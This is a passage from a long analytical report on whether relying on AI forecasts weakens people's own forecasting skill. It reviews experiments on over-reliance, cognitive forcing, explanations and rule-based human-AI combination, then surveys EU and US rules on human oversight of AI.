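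Colonoscopy is also very different from forecasting. The doctor has to notice something already on the screen and can inspect whatever the AI marks. A forecaster has to find and weigh evidence, and can't check the answer until the event happens.

### Learning with AI

The best evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill comes from a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). While practising mathematics, some students used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, others used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a control group used neither. The sessions covered about 15% of the year's curriculum, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

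During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group, which had no AI, and students with the hint-giving version did 127% better. When the researchers then took the chatbots away, students who had used the ordinary one did 17% worse than the control group. Students who had used the hint-giving version largely avoided this harm. Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" and so learned less from practice.

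These students were learning new material, so they didn't lose a skill they already had. Their closest equivalent in forecasting is a new analyst who asks an AI for every probability and never learns to estimate one. The analyst might learn even less than the students, because feedback on forecasts often takes months.

Learning with AI can also help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The result comes from past records of only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain it. But a system that shows trainees what they have missed could plausibly teach them to see it.

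### Giving up sooner

People can do worse after losing AI help even when they have had no time to forget anything. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. Some could use GPT-5 until the researchers removed it without warning. Everyone then answered three more questions without help and could skip any of them. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

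| Task | People | Correct after using AI | Correct in control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before giving anyone AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance.

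In the reading experiment, skipping explains about half of the gap. The share of questions skipped was seven percentage points higher among people who had used AI than in the control group. If they had attempted those extra questions and got about 90% right, as the control group did on the questions it attempted, the gap would have fallen from 13 points to about seven. Lower effort may also explain some of the rest, since people can attempt a question without trying hard. Participants received the same pay however well they did, so they had little reason to persist, whereas a trader with money at stake would have more.

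In the second experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later got 65% right, compared with 76% for those who mainly asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may have more to do with who they were than with how they used it. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI got 89% right, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had help. This suggests the non-users were unusually able or motivated to begin with.

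Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their study doesn't show whether the effect would last a day. They also cite a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information, reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI. This is relevant to analysts and investors, but it doesn't show that the workers' judgement got worse. People may reasonably make less effort on a task that a machine does well, and the survey relied on the workers' own reports.

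### The weather forecasters' example

Weather forecasters have used computer models since the 1950s. As the models improved, forecasters spent less time forecasting by hand from observations. They still compare models that disagree, correct errors that a model tends to make in a particular place, and decide when to warn the public.

This history doesn't show how much skill the forecasters lost. Their accuracy with the models doesn't show how well they would do without them, and those who learned the job with models have no obvious comparison group. They also find out within a day whether a forecast for tomorrow was right, an advantage most users of AI forecasts lack. Someone who forecasts elections gets far less feedback and could take years to notice that their judgement had slipped.

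### What people gain by forecasting

Making forecasts may change how people think about politics. The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes recruited people for a forecasting tournament and randomly assigned some to a group that made no forecasts. Harford (2018) reports in *Why good forecasters become better people* that, by the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies and were less inclined to assume that the other side was full of extremists.

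The tournament might have this effect because it makes people replace sweeping claims with probabilities and then keep score. The paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), gives the example of claims that Trump will either start a ruinous trade war or save American factory workers. A forecaster has to consider how each outcome could happen. Harford compares this to asking people how a flush toilet works, which usually shows them that they understand it less well than they thought.

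It's unclear how well the random assignment protects the result from selection bias. Good Judgment says that participants who "actively engaged" in forecasting during a two-year tournament were less polarised than non-forecasters. If the researchers left out people who stopped forecasting, those who remained may have been more open-minded from the start. The comparison also can't show whether people have to make forecasts themselves to become more moderate. Reading an AI's probabilities, with arguments on both sides, might have a similar effect.

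In a 2026 column, Harford uses these findings to argue against handing forecasting entirely to machines. He compares it to having an LLM write an essay. However good the essay is, the person who prompted it has missed the thinking involved in writing and revising. He makes the same point about scenario planning, which is useful partly because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think about the unexpected.

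The argument that people lose practice by relying on AI applies only when an AI forecast replaces one that a person would have made, and often it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten points out that a team of human superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so hardly anyone would hire one to check a news story. Someone who asks an AI about the story loses no practice, because they would otherwise have made no forecast.

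In her 2026 book *Prophecy*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). A bank that predicts a default can refuse a loan, and the applicant then has no chance to prove the prediction wrong. According to Hertford College, her Oxford college, Véliz thinks such predictions hide who is accountable and take away people's control over their own lives.

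Véliz could be right about power even if AI had no effect on anyone's forecasting skill. But if people lost that skill, they would find it harder to challenge the predictions she worries about. A loan applicant who knows what a base rate is can ask which group of borrowers the bank compared them with. Her argument is less relevant to a forecast of next month's inflation. In an interview with Warburton, she distinguishes prophecies, which tend to be grand claims, from ordinary weather forecasts.

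Véliz also claims that statements about the future are not factual. The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) objects that some seem to be true already, such as "two plus two will equal four tomorrow". Her concern about power doesn't depend on who is right about this.

### If machines forecast better

People have given up many skills to machines without much regret, and forecasting could be another. Suppose someone has a Brier score of 0.20 alone, the AI scores 0.15, and relying on the AI worsens their unaided score to 0.22. They gain 0.05 on each question where they can copy the AI and lose 0.02 on each question where they can't. Their overall score improves if they have the AI for more than two questions in seven.

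Some of the skill may also be easy to recover. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. A score of 0.20 would improve to between about 0.18 and 0.19. The participants hadn't spent years relying on AI, so retraining might work less well for people who had.

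Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, argues that human judgement matters less to forecasting than he once thought. Human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long, but an AI can do the analysis. The author thinks using the forecasts is the harder problem, because decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change its chances.

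In *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, expects that asking good questions will be the valuable skill once good answers are very easy to get. For example, asking on 1 September 2001 whether terrorists would carry out a major attack on the United States would have shown real insight, even though a good forecaster would have answered with a very low probability. By 15 September, anyone could have asked whether they would attack again.

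### Can people use forecasts if they no longer make them?

Gardner regards asking questions and answering them as different skills, and one of his examples supports this. The medical company Philips wanted sharper MRI scans, and its engineers worked on the machine. Its anthropologists watched the patients instead and saw that frightened people tense up and can't keep still. Philips then found that calming lights, sounds and pictures led to clearer images. The anthropologists found a better question through curiosity and observation, without needing to know how to estimate probabilities.

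Other questions are harder to choose without some forecasting experience. People who have worked through conditional forecasts, such as how the economy will do if a given party wins, are probably more likely to notice that they may learn little about the party's policies from even a correct answer.

People also have to decide when to distrust a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. Their answers, 1% and 2.2%, were unwelcome because his movement had put a lot of money and effort into achieving one. He rejected the forecasts, arguing that AI forecasters have little record on such unusual questions and that AI experts had sometimes beaten superforecasters on the future of AI. He admits that it looks bad to reject the first forecast that seriously challenged his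 views.

His reasons may be sound, but he could give them only because he knew how forecasters had performed on different kinds of question. Someone without that knowledge might accept every forecast or reject only the unwelcome ones.

Even if the 1% is right, whether the money is well spent depends on how much it raises the chance of a treaty. If a treaty were worth $2 billion, a $10 million campaign would pay for itself by raising the chance by half a percentage point, say from 1% to 1.5%. People can decide what a treaty is worth without being good forecasters, because that is a question of values. Estimating the campaign's effect takes another forecast, which an AI could also make, but only if someone realises they need to ask for it.

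No experiment seems to have tested whether practising forecasting makes people better at choosing questions or using AI forecasts. It is reasonable to expect practice to help with some of these tasks, but people might also learn them directly, without becoming good forecasters.

### A trial that could settle it

Researchers could recruit beginners and experienced forecasters, test them without AI, and then randomly assign them to three groups for six months. One group would forecast alone, and another would answer the same questions with an AI forecaster. Both would learn the outcomes as they became known. The third group would make no forecasts, so that the researchers could tell whether using AI does more harm than not practising.

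The researchers would then give everyone the same new questions in a supervised room, with ordinary news sources but no AI or prediction markets. They would repeat the test three months later to see whether any loss had lasted. To separate effort from skill, they could pay a randomly chosen half of each group for accuracy. If the AI users did worse only when they weren't paid, the problem would be lack of effort. If experienced forecasters who had used AI did worse than before even when paid, while those who had worked alone did not, that would be good evidence of lost skill. The analysis should include everyone originally assigned to a group, as far as possible, because people who dislike working without AI may be the most likely to drop out.

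The trial would need many questions as well as many people. Suppose the average forecasts of two groups typically differ by ten percentage points. Chance in how the events turn out would then give the difference between their Brier scores a standard error of up to about 0.1/√n, where n is the number of unrelated questions. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.02 requires a standard error of about 0.007, which takes about 200 questions. Variation between people would increase that number.

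The researchers could also give the same participants decisions with real payoffs, along with AI forecasts that included some mistakes, and measure how often each group spotted the mistakes, asked for the missing information and chose the better option. If people who had relied on AI did as well as people who had forecast alone, their worse forecasts without AI would matter much less.

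## Which designs keep people thinking for themselves?

In the most promising design, people write down their own forecast before they see the machine's, and a fixed rule then combines the two. In ten sets of past decisions, a version of this would have given more accurate answers than letting people revise their answers after seeing an AI's. Other designs make people wait, explain the machine's reasoning or show its confidence. Some of these lead people to follow fewer wrong answers, but none has clearly made people good at recognising which answers are wrong. A design that only makes people more resistant to the machine therefore reduces accuracy when the machine is better than they are.

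Researchers have tested most of these designs on tasks other than forecasting.

| Design | Task in the main tests | Forecasts of real events? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers, combined by rule | Medical images, fake reviews and videos, news headlines, re-arrests | Only the re-arrests, from old records |
| A delay, or a first answer of one's own | Replacing ingredients in meals | No |
| Explanations and confidence | Judging reviews, logic questions | No |
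| Experience of the AI's accuracy by subject | Grammar, travel planning, questions about pictures | No |
| Splitting the question | Knowledge, long documents, spotting deception | No |
| Limited changes to a model's forecast | Students' test scores | Yes, from old records |
| Free changes to a model's forecast | Demand for companies' products | Yes, before the events |

In the tests that used old records, only the researchers knew the outcomes in advance. The company forecasts are the only ones that people made as part of their jobs.

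### Forecast first, then combine by rule

An editor who sees a model's 70% forecast before thinking about a race may never form her own view. Asking for her forecast first prevents this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

The drawback is that people then tend to keep their first answer, even when the AI is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that avoids this by not leaving the final decision to that person. A person and an AI system answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

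Berger and colleagues tested the rule on existing data rather than new participants. They took ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, and calculated what the rule would have produced with every possible pair of people. It was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.5 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3).

The gain comes from cases where the person and the AI disagree. Out of 1,000 typical cases, the AI is right and the person is wrong in about 210, and the person is right and the AI is wrong in about 130.

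| Cases out of 1,000 | Right answers if the person sees the AI's advice and decides | Right answers if a second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| 210 where the AI is right and the first person is wrong | 71 | 149 |
| 130 where the AI is wrong and the first person is right | 104 | 61 |
| Total | 175 | 210 |

People who saw the AI's advice were good at ignoring it when it was wrong, mostly because they tended to ignore it even when it was right. They switched to a correct answer only 34% of the time. The second person, who had no first answer to defend, sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was correct.

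Whether the rule also beats the AI working alone depends on how good the people are. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, the researchers' formula for the rule's accuracy simplifies to

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)a$$

Suppose people are right 70% of the time. The middle column below assumes that they follow right and wrong advice as often as people did in the ten datasets.

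| AI alone | Person who sees the AI's advice | Two people and the AI, by rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 74% |
| 70% | 73% | 78% |
| 80% | 75% | 83% |
| 90% | 78% | 87% |

With people this good, the rule beats the AI alone until the AI is right about 84% of the time. Above that level, including the people's votes makes the forecasts less accurate.

These figures somewhat overstate the rule's accuracy because people and AI systems often make the same mistakes. In the real data, the second person rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, that rate would have been about the same as their overall accuracy. Using the observed rates for the tie-breaks in the 80% row lowers the rule's accuracy from 83% to about 80%, which is no better than the AI alone but still better than a person with advice.

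The rule also needs a second person to answer in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the gain may come from the extra person and not from the rule. The rule beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the second person was among the most accurate third, but did 1 to 3 points worse when that person was among the least accurate third. Berger and colleagues suggest keeping busy experts for the ties. A live trial might find smaller gains, because people who know that a rule can overrule them may try less hard.

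Only one of the ten datasets involved predicting the future. In it, people judged whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be re-arrested within three years, and the AI was right in 67% of cases. Election and price forecasts are usually probabilities or quantities, so the equivalent rule is a weighted average. Suppose an analyst's forecast is 40%, the model's is 70%, and the past errors of both justify giving the model a weight of 0.8. The combined forecast is 64%. If the analyst had revised her forecast herself and given the model a weight of 0.3, which is common in experiments on advice, she would have said 49%.

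The weight has to come from a record of both sources' errors, and it may be close to 1. In the comparison of new-venture forecasts described earlier, averaging people's judgements with the best LLM's did not help.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. Buçinca and her colleagues tested three versions of it with 199 people online. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI system gave suggestions with explanations and was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

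In the three forcing designs, some people had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to answer first and could then change their answer. The researchers compared these designs with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and with no AI at all. They found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the table combines them.

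| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made both choices correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

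Cognitive forcing clearly reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, though people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Accuracy over all the questions hardly changed, so cognitive forcing must have made people do worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they removed the right ingredient in about 67% of those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once.

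A design that raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the design would lower overall accuracy by two to three points. This break-even point is rough because the overall difference was well within chance. The same calculation for getting both choices right gives a break-even point of only 56%.

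Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system, but those differences could be due to chance. The better evidence of a trade-off is that people who trusted or liked their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose the design its users preferred could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most.

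The researchers also checked whether the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition. On questions where the AI was wrong, the share of people high in this trait who got both choices right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which may be chance. But both groups became much better at removing the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second), so whether the groups differ depends on the measure.

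Half a minute is enough time to form an opinion about a plate of food but not to read the polls in a Senate race, so a delay that short would probably help a forecaster less than having to write down a number and a reason for it.

### Why explanations disappoint

People seldom check each explanation an AI system gives, even though explanations should help them notice bad reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead form a general impression of the system's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation improves this impression.

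*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations under conditions that should have favoured them. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases that supported the answer.

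On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

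The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, so the researchers suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious errors. An explanation may therefore help people who already know enough to catch the error, but do little for those who consult a forecast because they know less than the AI.

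Better explanations didn't solve the problem of over-reliance. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Even a wrong answer can be argued persuasively, and LLMs can write a persuasive argument for almost any forecast.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. When the AI was confident, people saw only the case for its answer. When it was less confident, they also saw the case for the second most likely answer. This made people agree less with uncertain answers, as the researchers intended, but did not make them significantly more accurate, partly because the AI was still right about 18 of the 25 reviews it was least confident about. Someone who became more sceptical of all 25 would have rejected many right answers along with the seven wrong ones.

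Later research supports these doubts. Berger and colleagues compared their rule with 16 forms of explained advice from four of their datasets. The rule was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. Explanations did not consistently help people tell right advice from wrong. In one dataset, dermatologists judging possible skin cancers did no better with explained advice than with plain advice. The rule did worse only in a task where people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time in that task, so using a human to break ties was little better than chance.

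### Showing confidence and past accuracy

Showing people an AI's confidence helps only if that confidence is informative. The model that Bansal and colleagues used on reviews gave badly calibrated confidence scores, so they corrected the scores using a separate set of reviews before showing them to anyone. Their experiment can't show how much the scores helped, because everyone who saw the AI's answers also saw its confidence. In Buçinca's experiment, adding a warning when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference.

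A probability forecast expresses uncertainty but doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A 70% forecast based on a dozen good polls should change less when a new poll appears than a 70% forecast based on one. Someone with private information could consider the amount of evidence when deciding how far to move from the forecast, so it may be worth showing what a forecast is based on and how much it varies between runs. A narrow range between runs doesn't prove that the forecast is accurate, though, because every run can repeat the same mistake.

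Past accuracy may be more useful, especially when broken down by type of question. For example, a good overall record would hide AI forecasters' weakness on conditional questions.

People don't seem to learn quickly from experience that an AI's accuracy differs between tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI that was more accurate at some tasks than others. The tasks were grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each answer, people learned whether it was right and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. People whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher, although the subject had changed.

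Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule recommends. For example, suppose someone thinks an AI is right 80% of the time and holds this view as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier answers. If only three of the next ten answers are right, the estimate should fall to

$$\frac{8+3}{10+10} = 55\%$$

At half the recommended rate, it would still be around 68%.

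*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data behind this average and found that 67% of the time people didn't change their estimate at all. When they did change it, they moved nearly as far as Bayes' rule recommends. Some people may have changed their estimate slightly without bothering to report it. But if many people ignore single results, a running summary might inform them better than a message after each answer, though the paper didn't test one.

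Summarizing an AI's record by type of question can mislead readers, because small samples vary a lot by chance. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of getting any yes-or-no question right, whatever the subject, and a website shows its record in ten subjects with 20 questions each. Each percentage has a standard error of about 9 points, so the best and worst subjects will typically differ by more than 25 points through luck alone. Readers would then trust the AI too much in some subjects and too little in others. A useful display would group questions into broad categories and show how many questions each percentage is based on.

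Publishing a record can also cause algorithm aversion, even if the record shows that the model beats people.

### Splitting a question into parts

Someone who forecasts whether a government will fall this year could first estimate the chance of a confidence vote, say 50%, and then the chance that the government would lose one, say 40%. Multiplying these gives 20%. Splitting the forecast this way lets a person contribute where they know more than the machine. If a reporter learns of a rebellion and raises the estimated chance of defeat to 60%, the overall forecast rises to 30%. But the parts may omit something, such as the possibility here that the prime minister resigns without a vote.

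Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a similar division of labour, though on questions about general knowledge, science, long documents and detecting deception rather than on forecasts. GPT-5-mini broke each question into an average of about nine parts and answered them. People answered the parts on which the model had low confidence, about a fifth of the total, and the model then put together a final answer.

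The researchers also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They tested both methods only on the questions where the model was least confident, because human help should be most useful there.

On these questions, people alone were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%. People who saw the top two answers were right 38.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues take this gap as evidence of over-reliance. They found no such gap when people answered parts of the question.

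The evidence for that contrast is thin. The comparison covers 122 questions, of which the model got about 46 right, so the gains of 17.4 and 5.3 points amount to roughly eight and four questions. A significant gain in one group but not the other also doesn't show that the two gains differ. And it isn't clear what people saw when they answered the parts. Xu and colleagues say the method shows people the model's proposed answers, but later attribute the absence of over-reliance to people being unable to see its answers.

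The effect of splitting questions into parts varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long documents and by 10 on factual questions that required a search. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions and didn't change on deception, though there were only about 15 questions per source on average. When people had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model split the question into parts about gardening, so nobody was asked about the AI's behavior. Someone who helps divide up a forecast might notice such an omission, but someone who sees only one part probably won't.

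Xu and colleagues also tried sending whole questions to people when the model's confidence was low. On 952 questions, this raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. The model's confidence was little help in identifying those questions, and no help for the deception questions. All the participants were members of the public, so experts might have contributed more.

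### Letting people change the forecast

Some people refuse to use a good model because they can't correct it when they think it is wrong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether a little control over the model would make such people willing to use it. In the first of three studies, 288 people predicted, on a scale from 0 to 100, how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Everyone knew that a statistical model was available and that its predictions were off by 17.5 points on average.

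Some participants had to choose between using only the model's predictions and using only their own. Others could choose the model and still adjust its predictions, either changing each one by up to 10 points or changing half of them by any amount. People were much more likely to choose the model if they could change its predictions, and their results were better. In a later study, the size of the permitted change made little difference to how many people chose the model.

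This makes it attractive to let people change predictions only slightly. Even someone who moved every prediction 10 points in the wrong direction would have an average error of no more than 27.5. Dietvorst and colleagues found that, once people had received feedback, they made more accurate predictions when their changes were limited than when they could make any change they liked. People were about equally satisfied with both.

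Adjustable forecasts mainly correct under-reliance. They get people to use a good model, and they might also get people to use a bad one. They work for human advice as well, since participants in an additional study preferred another person's predictions when they could change them.

Companies offer better evidence on how people change forecasts in practice. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) covers about 66,000 forecasts of product sales from three manufacturers and a retailer. A computer projected future sales from past sales, and staff then met to decide whether to change its forecast. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The retailer changed 8% of its weekly forecasts in one group of products and 14% in another.

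| | Typical upward change (median) | Typical downward change (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 20% | 14% |
| Retailer | 33% | 27% |

The published version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), reports that upward changes were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and were more often in the wrong direction. The researchers see this as a sign of optimism.

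Changing a forecast in the right direction can still make it worse if the change is too large. Suppose the computer forecasts sales of 100 units and a promotion raises them to 110. Changing the forecast to 115 cuts the error from 10 units to 5, but changing it to 125 increases the error to 15. A change helps only if it is less than twice what is needed. Large upward changes are therefore risky when the staff who propose them also planned the promotion and hope it will succeed.

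Small changes carry a different risk, since people may have no good reason to make them. In laboratory experiments that Fildes and colleagues review, people often adjusted a forecast without any extra information because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, they continued even though a display showed that their changes were making the forecasts worse and costing them money. Changes tended to help when people had reliable information about a specific event that the model didn't take into account.

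An editor who lowers a model's odds because a candidate withdrew this morning has a much better reason than one who feels that 70% is too high. A newsroom or company could require people to name the event behind each change and then check whether such changes had improved the forecasts. This would also show whether people were changing forecasts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Fildes and colleagues cite a study of a large multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought that office politics influenced their forecasts.

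### Talking it over

Discussion with other people could expose a bad forecast, since a colleague may know something that the machine and the first person both missed. The evidence for this is weak, because the experiment with executives depended on a single share price and compared discussion with AI advice. It didn't test whether discussion protects people who have already seen a machine's forecast.

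Discussion can make matters worse if everyone arrives with the same number. Berger and colleagues' tie-breaker is useful because that person answers separately, and they cite research showing that people who see each other's judgements may agree too early. Writing down individual forecasts before the meeting would preserve the differences between members and let the group check later whether its discussion had improved on a simple average of those forecasts.

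### When the machine is better than the person

In each of eight earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues list, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study of house price estimates, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the AI's help, and $200,000 for the AI alone. A design that made people more independent of the AI might have made the assisted estimates less accurate.

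A person can still be useful in such cases because their disagreement warns that the AI may be wrong. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right about 85% of the time when the person had independently given the same answer, and about 62% of the time when the person had given a different one. The AI was still more likely to be right when they disagreed, so overruling it every time would have reduced accuracy. But checking the answer again is more useful when they disagree than when they agree, and people can give this warning only if they answer before seeing the AI's answer.

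The person's forecast can therefore be useful even if it has little or no weight in the final forecast. An organisation could publish the model's forecast, or one that gives the model nearly all the weight, and still have its analysts record their own before seeing the model's. Large gaps between the two would prompt someone to ask what information the analyst has that the model lacks. The records would also show whether the analysts were improving and whether the weight on the model was still right.

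Analysts may stop trying if they know that their forecasts hardly count. Paying them for the accuracy of their first forecast would give them a reason to keep trying, whatever the organisation publishes. To save time, the organisation could ask for these forecasts on a random fifth of the questions. That would mean 40 extra forecasts for every 200 questions, but the other 160 would have no first forecast to serve as a warning.

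## What do governments and regulators ask of those who use forecasts?

Few rules apply to someone who uses an AI forecast of an election or a share price. EU law will require human oversight of AI in certain uses, such as credit scoring, but forecasting elections and markets isn't among them. In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their detailed instructions on how to question a model with looser guidance that leaves out LLMs. Governments publish very little about how their own officials use AI forecasts. No study seems to have examined whether any of these rules makes people rely on forecasts more sensibly.

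### Who uses the forecasts

Governments wanted better forecasts long before today's LLMs existed. *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* describes a series of tournaments that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran to improve human and computer-based forecasts of world events.

AI forecasting companies now have paying customers. The Straits Times reports that Mantic has worked for the British government, but doesn't name a department or a decision. Mantic also gives a large American company scenarios for how its industry's regulation might develop, and some of Mantic's customers use its forecasts when deciding what to trade. A founder of FutureSearch suggests that others may want help choosing which medical treatments to fund.

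Public records add little. A British government notice on Contracts Finder (2024) describes a £66,201 contract of less than three months for "assessing and forecasting AI developments, outcomes and risks". The forecasts are about AI, and people may well have made them. IT Brief UK reports on a larger programme in which the company Altana uses AI to show officials risks in supply chains. That programme mostly monitors current conditions and leaves officials to judge what will happen next.

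None of this shows how much weight officials give an AI forecast. Measuring that would require records of their estimates before and after they saw the forecast, and governments have little reason to release them on sensitive subjects.

Buying accurate forecasts doesn't help if nobody believes them. *Do People Listen to Cassandra?* (2025), a psychology paper on persuasion and accuracy in geopolitical forecasts, is named after the prophet in Greek myth who was always right and never believed. It starts from the premise that superforecasters and averaging can make forecasts more accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't make them useful.

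Officials can't see how accurate a forecast is when they receive it, so they have to rely on other signs, such as the adviser's confidence. This can reward exaggeration. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and an official who thinks the chance is 50% moves 30% of the way towards any advice. An honest forecast of 60% moves the official to 53%, while an exaggerated forecast of 95% moves the official to 63.5%, which is closer to the truth. But an official who fully trusted the adviser would be exactly right with the honest forecast and 35 points too high with the exaggerated one. Advisers who exaggerate to overcome officials' doubts also ruin their own track record, which was the best reason to trust them.

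### What each rule covers

| Rule | What it calls for | Who checks | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | The system's maker, then national authorities | Duties start in December 2027 for most listed uses |
| US guidance on banks' models, 2011 | Independent checks, yearly reviews, records of overrides | Bank examiners | Withdrawn |
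| US guidance on banks' models, 2026 | Challenge by independent experts | Bank examiners | Not enforceable, excludes LLMs |
| US framework for examining banks' use of AI, 2026 | Reviewers with the time and authority to reject an AI's output | Examiners of national banks | Creates no new requirements |
| US proposal on brokers' predictive tools, 2023 | Removal of conflicts of interest | Securities regulator | Withdrawn |
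| US standards for intelligence analysts | Standard terms for probability, description of sources | The agencies themselves | In force, no separate test for AI forecasts |

### The EU's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

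The high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but not those that forecast inflation or share prices. It also includes AI intended to influence an election or how people vote. A news site that publishes election odds to inform its readers is not covered, even if the odds persuade some of them not to vote, because coverage depends on the system's intended purpose. The list also exempts tools that help campaigns organise, if voters never see the output directly. Article 14 would therefore not apply to a party that used an AI forecast to decide where to send its canvassers.

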